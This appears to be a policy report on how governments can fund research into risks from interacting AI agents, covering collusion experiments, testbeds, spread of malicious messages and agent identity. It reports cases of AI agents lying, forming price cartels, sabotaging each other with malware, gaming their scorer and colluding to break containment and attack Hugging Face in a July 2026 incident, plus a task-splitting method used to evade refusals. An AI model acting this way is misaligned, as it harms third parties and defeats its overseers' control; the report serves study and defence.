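# How government research programmes can be designed to reduce risks from multi-agent AI systems

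## What multi-agent AI systems are and why governments fund research on them

A multi-agent AI system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. An agent asked to arrange a trip compares flights, fills in the booking form and pays, whereas a chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. Groups of agents can fail in ways that testing each agent alone does not reveal, and public agencies in Britain and the United States have begun to fund research into those failures.

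### Agents and their principals

The word "agent" is not precisely defined. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes an agent as a system that perceives its environment, acts on its own for some period towards a goal, and recognises when it should hand control back to a human. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation's catalogue of such risks, acknowledges that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear.

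For policy, it matters who each agent's principal is, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. A software company might use one agent to write code, another to test it and a third to fix any faults the tests find. The company is the principal of all three, so it can read every log, rewrite every instruction and switch them all off. It might use several agents because parts of a job may have to happen at the same time in different places, because the whole job may be too complex for a single agent, or because a team can carry on when one member breaks down.

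A multi-principal system is one whose agents act for different people or organisations. For example, a shopper's agent might negotiate with a retailer's agent on a marketplace owned by a third party. Each party can inspect and correct its own agent, but nobody has the authority or the records to inspect and correct the whole interaction. The case for public research depends mostly on these systems.

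### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by what the agents are after and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible aims fail to act together. For example, two self-driving cars might both try to make way for an ambulance but block the road because one pulls left and the other pulls right. Hammond and colleagues simulated a similar situation. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars yield to the right, and another on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left, then gave both copies descriptions of the same road scenes. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The team created the conflict deliberately, so this rate doesn't predict how often such failures would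 happen on real roads. But testing either model against its own country's rules would probably have revealed no fault.

Conflict happens when agents with differing aims harm one another or third parties. The catalogue's most everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose one later and cancel the rest. The formal definition covers any outcome, among agents whose interests partly diverge, that could have been better for at least one of them without making any other worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as war. In GovSim, a benchmark that put 15 language models in charge of a shared lake, a common pasture and a pollution problem, even the best models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is certainly out of date.

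Agents collude when they cooperate against the interests of the people they should serve or against the rules they should follow. For example, rival petrol stations might each let an AI agent set their prices, and the agents might learn that none of them gains by undercutting the others. Drivers would then pay more, even though no manager had contacted a competitor. Hammond and colleagues include the German retail petrol market among their historical cases.

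They expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. If that is right, a research programme that spends most of its money on helping agents work together smoothly is funding work on the problem most likely to shrink anyway.

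Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on any of these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents hold private information, which can lead them to deceive one another, to bargain badly or to misread a partner with the same goal.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can alter the behaviour of the whole group, and an error can pass from one agent to the next in a cascade.
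- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of the people who deploy and use agents, can favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can set off feedback loops that nobody predicted.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make credible promises miss bargains that would have helped everyone, while an agent that can bind itself irrevocably can also make threats.
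- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless systems can have goals or capabilities that none of its parts has.
- Multi-agent security: many interacting agents offer attackers new targets and new methods, such as a swarm attack or a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent.

The list may not be exhaustive, and its items overlap. For example, a cascade of false information through a network of agents is a network effect, and it is also a security problem if someone starts it deliberately.

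Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS use the term emergent behaviour for anything a whole system does that could not be deduced from its components individually. They call a risk systemic when its consequences could reach a large part of society. One of their examples is a mistake in an electricity grid run by many AI agents that leads to a widespread blackout. They identify risks by constructing scenarios, which is a reasonable way to find out what to look for but does not show how often these risks occur.

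### How far deployment has gone

The phrase "before deployment at scale" was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses, though some were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it expected millions of agents from different organisations to be communicating, negotiating and transacting "soon". The announcement, which opened a joint funding call of up to $10 million, does not say how many agents were already in use. A month later, OpenAI's systems broke out of containment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *These 5 AI risks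 have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the event alongside expert warnings of catastrophe.

How often agents of different principals act on one another's output would be a more useful measure of multi-agent risk than the number of agents. A few hundred agents that set prices in the same market may pose more serious multi-agent problems than a million that each do one person's filing. These interactions can become more frequent without anyone deciding to build a multi-agent system. For example, a specialist in AI risk, commenting anonymously on the education sector in late 2025, described schools where students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools (tutoring bots, writing assistants, grading systems, proctoring software) that could end up reinforcing one another's mistakes.

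It is too late for research to come before all multi-agent systems are deployed. Teams of agents working for one principal are already in use, and some have done damage. But the evidence so far suggests that research can still come before the spread of open markets and shared platforms where agents with many different owners routinely deal with each other.

### Where experts rank the risk

The comment about schools came from an expert panel described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only in fields they said they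 knew, and 109 said they knew about multi-agent risks.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed by 2030. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and firms carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

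Multi-agent risk was not among the five risks rated most severe, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Those five had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so multi-agent risk scored no higher than 3.44. It was also not among the five risks that the full panel most often picked as a top concern, the fifth of which was picked by 21.6% of the experts. Still, the panel gave it a 5% to 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions in place. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and only five stayed above 10%.

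That figure is probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consists of risk specialists with no record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such surveys may worry more than their peers, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. The ranking, however, may understate the risk from multi-agent systems, which one panellist described as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own." If a hundred cooperating agents break into a power company, an expert can reasonably classify that as a cyberattack, and the harm then doesn't count towards the multi-agent category even though cooperation between agents contributed to it.

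The larger gap for research funders is that the study left out tractability. The panel judged how severe each risk might be, but nobody assessed which risks funding could reduce. Money may be better spent on a moderate risk that few people have studied than on a severe one that many already study.

### Why the money should be public

If a laboratory pays to develop a method for detecting when two pricing agents begin to collude, and then publishes it, every rival can use the method for free, and one firm's use leaves no less for others. Economists call such a method a public good and expect private firms to supply too little of it. The laboratory could keep the method secret, but then it would protect only against collusion by the laboratory's own agents, and in a multi-principal system the problem may start with another party's agents.

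Firms also lack the data. A developer has records of what its own agents sent and received, while the reasoning at the other end of each exchange sits on another company's servers. One of the Delphi panellists imagined 100 or 200 linked agents spread over three continents and asked who would be able to audit them. Google DeepMind, which has as good a view as anybody, wrote that no single laboratory can solve multi-agent safety alone. (It was announcing a grant programme at the time, and funders have an interest in the importance of what they fund.)

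Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. Their panel judged users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and developers mostly less so. This is a good argument for government action, but not obviously for funding research. Saeri and colleagues use it to argue for regulation, liability and mandatory insurance, all of which shift the cost back onto firms. The case for funding research rests more on the shared knowledge and the missing data, since a firm that must pay for every accident still cannot study exchanges it cannot see.

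One objection to public funding is that companies that sell agents already have strong reasons to make them reliable. A customer whose purchasing agent is cheated by a supplier's agent will change vendor. The Delphi panel rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, through lawsuits, lost reputation and regulatory action. Google DeepMind is also contributing its own money. On this view, a public programme may pay for work that firms would have done anyway, and perhaps done better, since they know their products.

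The objection holds almost completely for teams of agents under one principal, because the buyer suffers the failure and can complain to the seller. It also holds for much of miscoordination. It fails when an agent does what its buyer hoped but harms other people. The petrol station owner has no complaint about an agent that keeps prices high, and the diner with six reservations has no complaint either. The losers are drivers and restaurateurs who never bought anything from the vendor. Public money adds most in such cases, and a programme that funds general reliability instead could be accused of subsidising product development.

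### Timing, and the means of paying

A funder who accepts this still has to decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change early on, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. The protocols that AI agents use to identify and pay one another, for example, are easiest to change before millions of agents rely on them, which is also when there is least to observe. One of the Delphi panellists feared that people would depend so heavily on a system of agents that they could not switch it off to find a fault.

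Research can ease the dilemma by producing some of the knowledge early, especially in testbeds, which are controlled environments where many agents interact and researchers measure their joint behaviour. How much this helps depends on whether agents behave the same way in a testbed as they do outside it, so Hammond and colleagues call for studies that test this.

Governments can fund research on multi-agent AI systems in several ways. With open grants, a funder names a broad area and researchers propose their own projects. An ARPA-style programme, such as Scaling Trust at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs for a limited time under a director who chooses the goals and can start, change or stop projects. A prize pays whoever first achieves a given result, so it works only if the funder can specify that result in advance. Government laboratories employ their own scientists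 and can build skills, and sometimes confidential access to companies' systems, that outlast any single project. A set-aside reserves a fixed share of a technology's research budget for studying its risks, so that funding for risk research grows with the rest of the budget. In a commissioned review, a ministry or regulator asks experts to gather the evidence on a specific question and report by a set date.

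## Research questions on how populations of agents behave

In June 2026, five funders opened a joint call for research on large groups of AI agents with different owners: Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Only ARIA spends public money, but the call is still a good guide for governments because its funders had to decide which problems companies would probably leave unsolved.

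### The joint call

The fund is worth up to $10 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Under the rules in the foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project or pilot study, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious project. Projects last one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each.

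Universities, research institutes and other non-profits in any country could lead a project. Companies could join only as partners, and independent researchers needed a non-profit to manage the money for them. Schmidt Sciences, which runs the process, pays for longer projects one year at a time and renews the grant if the work is going well.

Reviewers also apply a test they call "philanthropic fit", which asks whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This turns the economic argument for public funding into a selection rule, but the rule is hard to apply because it requires forecasting what companies will do, and applicants have a strong incentive to be pessimistic. The exclusions are easier to check. The funders will not pay for product development, for the safety of single agents, for work that mainly makes agents more capable, or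 for any solution that needs one overseer controlling all the agents. The last exclusion matters most because no such overseer exists in an open market.

Applications closed in August, and the funders promised decisions in autumn 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of early October, so outsiders can't yet judge how strictly reviewers applied the test.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* divides the research agenda into four clusters: testbeds, the science of agent networks, agent infrastructure, and oversight and control. Work on infrastructure and oversight depends on the first two. For example, a team that invents a way to detect collusion needs a testbed where agents collude in order to try it.

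### What a testbed has to do

Schmidt Sciences describes the lack of realistic environments as the first major bottleneck. Researchers have learned a good deal from simple games and simulated villages, but the funders want to see many agents built on the most capable models, working over long periods with tools, memories, budgets and ways to talk to each other. They set five requirements:

- Scale: the testbed can hold a realistic number of agents, with a realistic variety of tools and knowledge.
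- Fidelity: the agents behave as the most capable agents do, and are not crude approximations of them.
- External validity: researchers can state the real conditions under which a result should hold, and the conditions under which it should not.
- Safety: researchers can study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
- Reproducibility: other teams can repeat an experiment and compare their methods on it.

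Realistic agents are expensive to run, so researchers have to trade the size of a simulation against its realism. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each decision by a top model costs five cents of computing and that an agent makes 1,000 decisions in a run. One agent then costs $50 per run, and a population of 1,000 costs $50,000. Twenty runs, which is not many if chance affects the results, would cost $1 million and use up the largest grant on offer. A researcher could simulate a million simple rule-following programs for much less, but the results would not show how more realistic agents behave.

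Even reading the records is expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July 2026 that involved about 1,200 agents. In six days, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which is more than a whole grant in the lower tier. It used most of the credits to have other AI systems analyse what the agents had written.

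To get round this problem, Schmidt Sciences suggests training smaller, cheaper models to imitate top models and filling most of the testbed with the imitations. This works if the differences between the imitation and the original have little effect on how the group behaves. Sometimes a small difference has a very large effect, as the cascade example below shows, so the imitations would need to be tested in groups as well as individually.

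Fidelity also conflicts with reproducibility, because the most capable models are usually private and their owners change or withdraw them. METR could not run the model that was mainly responsible for the July incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers no longer had access either. Researchers can repeat an experiment for years with an open model, which anyone can download and keep, but it may lag behind the models that companies deploy.

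External validity is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because it means comparing the testbed with real behaviour, and many separate companies hold the records of that behaviour. A funder can pay for servers and salaries, but it can get those records only if the companies agree. Negotiating access for all its grantees at once may be the most useful thing a public agency can do. ARIA is also funding its own testbed, the Scaling Trust Arena.

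### Whether single agents predict the group

The second cluster starts with how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a thousand agents together if they know how each one behaves. Sometimes they can predict it almost completely. If every agent that prepares tax returns makes an error in 1% of them, a thousand agents working separately will also make errors in 1%. The prediction fails when what one agent does depends on what the others do.

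In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to groups. One example is corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets its principal correct it or shut it down. He cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible while the group is not. A simple case might be two agents that both obey an order to stop but also restart any partner that has gone quiet, so that someone who stops one of them will soon find it running again.

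Attackers have already exploited the same gap. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its Claude models for espionage. The hackers had one agent divide the campaign into tasks and gave those tasks to other agents. Each task looked harmless, so a test of whether Claude refuses harmful requests would not have revealed this risk.

There is also some evidence, however, that researchers can trace a group's behaviour to a trait of its members. In one round of Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending businesses, Claude agents lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to two parts of their training, one on running a business and one on resisting agents that try to exploit them. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both parts out of the training of a later model,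 Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has reported which part was responsible. But resistance to exploitation seems desirable in a single agent, and a developer would need to test several agents together to discover that it might come with a tendency to form cartels.

Emergent agency occurs when a group acts as if it were one agent. The funders want definitions of it that researchers could use in practice, because several existing ones require more observations and interventions than anyone could carry out.

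Schmidt Sciences also wants to know whether agent populations go through "phase transitions", a term from physics. Water changes very little as it cools from 20 degrees to 1 degree, then freezes at 0 degrees. A population of agents would have a phase transition if a small change in one quantity, such as the number of agents or connections between them, moved the whole group from one kind of behaviour to another. Google DeepMind says that new group behaviours can emerge suddenly and that nobody has the tools to predict or measure such changes. Experiments on AI agents haven't yet established how common these transitions are, but the mathematics of how things spread shows how one could happen.

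### A cascade example

Suppose that an attacker takes over one agent with a malicious message, and that every agent taken over sends the message to 8 others. The message succeeds against each recipient with probability 0.10. The first agent then takes over 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 others on average, those agents take over 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first agent, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

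An attack like this is a nuisance that goes away without any intervention.

Now suppose that a software update raises the probability to 0.15. Each agent then takes over 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 others on average, so each round is expected to be 20% larger than the last. The expected total after 20 rounds is about 225, and it keeps growing until too few new agents remain to sustain the spread. In a large population where agents contact each other at random, an attack that takes hold would take over about 31% of them. Attacks can spread through the population only if the probability is above 1/8, or 0.125.

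Testing agents one at a time would show little difference between the two versions. If a tester tried the message 100 times on each, the message would succeed about 10 times against the old version and 15 times against the new one, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The tester would need nearly 700 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

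Better testing of single agents would not be enough either, because the spread of an attack depends just as much on how many others each agent contacts. If the probability of takeover per contact stays at 0.10 but a platform lets agents message 11 others instead of 8, each compromised agent takes over 1.1 others on average, and the attack can spread even though the agents themselves have not changed.

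A testbed can miss the danger too. Even with the probability at 0.15, about 65% of attacks that start with one agent die out early by luck, so a team that ran the experiment once would probably see nothing alarming. After ten runs, the chance that every attack has died out early falls to about 1%. This is one reason to include the cost of repeated runs when setting the size of grants.

The arithmetic assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may be badly wrong for AI agents, since thousands of them can be copies of one model. Suppose 10% of malicious messages fool every copy and the other 90% fool none. Tests of single agents would still find an average success rate of 0.10, but one attack in ten would take over every agent it reached. Anderson thinks that AI laboratories and outside evaluators underestimate this kind of shared failure, and recommends that monitoring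 systems use different models from the agents they monitor. A funder could cheaply and usefully measure how often the same messages fool different agents.

### Pricing experiments

Researchers studying group behaviour have a clear benchmark in pricing, because they can calculate what competing sellers would charge and compare that with what agents charge.

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2020. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program scores how well each action has worked in each situation and gradually favours the actions with the highest scores. Their programs played a repeated Bertrand game, in which sellers choose prices at the same time, see the results and choose again. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, though nobody had designed them to collude.

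In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised September 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave language models the same kind of task to test whether they would reach high prices without instructions to collude, and why. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to have tested this by experiment. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own, and innocent-looking phrases in their instructions could change how high the prices went. The models seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. This is awkward for regulators, because a manager might consider it ordinary prudence to tell an agent to avoid price wars.

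Why would avoiding a price war keep prices high? Imagine two sellers who each earn 100 a month at competitive prices and 120 a month when both charge more. If one of them undercuts, it earns 150 for a month. The other then returns to the competitive price for good, and both earn 100 from then on. Undercutting therefore gains 30 once and loses 20 in every later month. If a seller values next month's money at a fraction δ of this month's, high prices are worth keeping when

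20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

which means when δ is at least 0.6. A patient seller keeps the price up and an impatient one undercuts, and neither needs to send the other a message.

If this reasoning is right, collusion should weaken when the sellers differ. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Each period, an agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but it wasn't told how demand worked. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by changing the time horizon in their instructions, and gave some agents less information about their rivals' past prices. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours of computing.

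| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
| --- | --- |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data and one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent on a larger model and one on a smaller model | 21% |
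| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, as predicted. An agent with little data cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it, so it cannot credibly threaten to respond. The language models and the Q-learning programs never settled into lasting collusion within 1,000 periods, apparently because the programs could not interpret the models' cooperative signals. A difference in model size did not weaken collusion; the larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed.

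The results for three, four and five sellers show that small tests can mislead. A researcher who had tried two sellers and then three would have seen the price rise from 22% to 36% above the competitive level, and might have predicted a much larger increase with five. Instead, collusion broke down. Some of the rise with three sellers may reflect a lower baseline, since the competitive price usually falls as sellers join a market. Still, Keppo and colleagues found that three agents could keep prices high but took longer than two to reach that point, and either result would be difficult to predict from tests of one agent.

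If diversity protects buyers, the number of companies supplying the agents matters. A thousand shops might compete well if each used a different pricing tool, but would look more like the uniform groups in these experiments if they all used agents from one or two laboratories. Field evidence on older pricing software fits this. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that the software raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it.

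Two other experiments suggest that price monitoring would miss some forms of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulated firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply. Without communicating, they divided the products among themselves, so that each firm had a market largely to itself. In the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, the experimenter told agents only to maximise their profits and gave them an optional chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices. The work is informal, and the instructions described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, which may have discouraged it from considering the law. The experiment would be worth repeating with instructions that a real company might write.

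These experiments cannot show how often AI agents collude in real markets, because they leave out new competitors who might enter when prices are high, customers who complain and lawyers who review the agents' instructions. Keppo and colleagues say that real pricing by language models is too recent to have produced public data on a useful scale. In additional tests with GPT-5-mini, a proprietary model, they also found that agents respond to instructions to avoid collusion. This is encouraging, but the company that would have to write the instruction profits from leaving it out. Pricing programs already interact often. *Institutional AI* cites a 2016 study that found automated repricing widespread on Amazon Marketplace.

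Schmidt Sciences would probably reject many of these designs today. Its call excludes "toy systems", including classical games and simple auctions, unless the applicant has a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. The rule makes sense for a small fund that wants to move the field forward, but it can exclude simple games in which economists can calculate the competitive price and so tell when agents have exceeded it. Nobody can do this reliably in a realistic economy with thousands of products. A larger public programme could fund simple and realistic versions of the same market and check whether their results agree.

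### A simulated marketplace

Microsoft researchers simulated a more realistic market in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). On its platform, assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent searches the platform, writes to several restaurants' agents, compares their offers, and then orders and pays. At the start, it has no information about which restaurants can meet the request, and the restaurants' agents have none about the customer's budget. The researchers invented all the customers and all the businesses, which included Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

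The best models came close to the ideal result for customers when the search function worked perfectly, but results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

A tester could discover this bias by giving a single agent several offers and changing their order, but the effect on the market is harder to see in such a test. If the first offer nearly always wins, a restaurant gains more from a faster agent than from better food, and its competitors have the same incentive. Businesses might also exploit the bias deliberately. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learned, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which left customers worse off.

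The experiment can't show how large these effects would be on a real platform. Its agents could search, exchange messages, make offers and pay, but they could not leave reviews or demand refunds. A restaurant that won orders through speed and served terrible food might later lose business in reality, but it would not have in the experiment. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the bias may have changed. Bansal and colleagues published the software for anyone to use and designed it so that others can add reviews and refunds. A funder could therefore pay to repeat the experiment with current models at low cost, which might be a better use of a small grant than building another marketplace from scratch.

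### Agents that share a workplace

Agents can also damage each other's work when they aren't competing for customers. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic had several Claude agents work on a shared codebase with conflicting tasks. For example, one agent might be told to rewrite the software in one programming language while another was told to use a different one. Agents often tried to stop or shut down the others, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

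This usefully complements GovSim, the benchmark with the shared lake and pasture, where each agent gains by taking more than its share. Anthropic's agents had nothing to gain for themselves, only instructions that could not all be carried out. This could easily happen in an ordinary company when two departments give their agents inconsistent orders.

Anthropic designed the tasks to clash, so the experiment cannot show how often real instructions clash. It may also overstate how far a conflict would go before someone noticed, since staff at a real company would presumably ask why their software kept changing language. A funder might want to know whether agents that discover a conflict ask their principals, negotiate or fight, and whether their behaviour changes when the principals are rival firms.

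### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence on how a large group of agents behaves comes from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some of these agents noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a system that all the agents used to install software.

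METR, which OpenAI invited to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. The agents were mostly trying to trick the program that would score their work. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face to learn more about how the scoring worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

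The group developed a structure that nobody had given it. One agent became an organiser and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of success but would give the others information. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. Someone who knew only that each agent was trying to score well on its own task would hardly have predicted this behaviour.

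According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as subordinates to a coordinating agent. Such deference is helpful in a team that serves one company, but it made agents that were supposed to work alone easy to recruit.

It is less clear that the group could do more than its members could alone. METR judges that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run, because some experiments needed an agent to volunteer to sacrifice its own task. But during the period METR studied, the group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Anderson reports that in a separate test by Anthropic, a coordinated group of agents found about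 as many software flaws as agents working separately, once the researchers adjusted for the amount of text the agents had processed. Anderson suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks, where speed matters and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look.

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it, though some perhaps only briefly. This is the figure that looks most like evidence of contagion. Agents wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to help their peers. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious, according to the forum page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

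However, the 533 were not typical agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. So the figure might show that agents follow a crowd, or that agents willing to cheat in one way are willing to cheat in another. Many of them also ran on the same model and faced the same kind of impossible task, so they might have reached the same decision separately.

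There are other reasons to be careful about applying the incident to everyday use. OpenAI had switched off some of its monitoring for the test and used models that refuse fewer hacking requests than usual. All the agents had the same principal, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents from rival companies would treat each other. METR's investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, but OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact confidential information. The investigators also had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI systems they describe as often unreliable. One commenter on the forum page argued that outside investigators should have the independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

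A testbed could distinguish between the two explanations for the 90%. Researchers would randomly assign agents to two sets and give both the same impossible task and the same opportunity to cheat. Agents in the first set would work alone, while those in the second would find messages from peers who had already joined an attack on a simulated target. If both sets attacked equally often, the problem would lie in the individual agents, where their developer could look for it. If the second set attacked far more often, researchers could vary the number of peers from one to several hundred to find out whether participation rises gradually or jumps at some point.

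## Research questions on identity, commitments and oversight

A marketplace that wanted to ban agents for joining an attack would have to recognise them if they returned under another name. It would also need to hold agents to their promises, find out which agent caused a loss, and slow down large groups of agents before damage spread. Governments, platforms and parties to a contract all need at least partial solutions to these four problems to enforce rules on interacting agents.

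Most of the proposed solutions are agent infrastructure, meaning shared technical systems that sit outside the agents and shape how they interact. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training an agent to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts.

### What an agent identifier would contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID with two parts. The first is an identifier, a unique string that refers to one running instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The second is a set of attributes, which might include the instance's past incidents, its model's safety test results, its instructions, and any instances that it created or that created it. Similarly, an inspector can use an aircraft's tail number to look up that aircraft's maintenance history.

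*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds the agent's owner, software version, creation and expiry dates, and a hash of the model's parameters, which is a short code computed from them that would change if any parameter changed. Agents with different owners need global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes these from local identifiers, which work only within one provider's systems.

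Existing methods for identifying people and devices can't reliably tell AI agents apart or recognise the same agent across services. A user account distinguishes one customer from another, but not the agents working for the same customer. An access token for a hotel-booking service works only with that service, so the hotel can't use it to find out that the same agent also caused trouble at an airline. Internet addresses change, and several users may share one. An agent's stated name is unreliable because an impostor can use it too.

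A deeper problem is that a user could copy an agent a thousand times, along with its memory and credentials, and every copy could present the same genuine ID. IDs for people and drones avoid this problem because a person or a drone can be in only one place at a time. If one copy of an agent commits fraud, a marketplace that cancels the ID also shuts out 999 honest copies. If the marketplace instead gives every copy a new ID, a dishonest agent can escape its record by copying itself.

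Modified agents are just as hard to identify. A minor update to the model changes the hash even if the agent behaves almost exactly as before, while a malicious instruction in the agent's memory can transform its behaviour without changing the hash. If an owner merges an agent that has a clean record with one that has a history of fraud, it isn't clear which record the merged agent should inherit.

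Part of the answer may be to link agents to people or companies, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of the person or company and ties it to the agent. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for a legal investigation. Binding makes it harder for one person to pose as many. As an example of this problem, Chan and colleagues cite someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through multiple fake accounts.

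The main objection to agent IDs is privacy. Loss of anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers, and a leaked log of IDs would help attackers find the most valuable agents to target. Certificates can also mislead. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, and a 2009 study found certified sites significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents could have a large effect, such as in financial transactions. They would let services slow down agents without IDs but not exclude them.

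A funded team could probably write rules for copying, updating, merging and cancelling IDs within two years, then test them in a simulated marketplace where some agents try to escape bad records. Marketplaces and payment companies would be the natural first users because they can already decide whom to serve.

### Promises without a court

Two manufacturers' agents might both benefit from sharing data on faulty parts, but each may wait for the other to go first. People usually solve this problem with a contract that a court will enforce. Going to court is too slow and expensive for an agreement worth a few cents, and the agents' owners may be in different countries.

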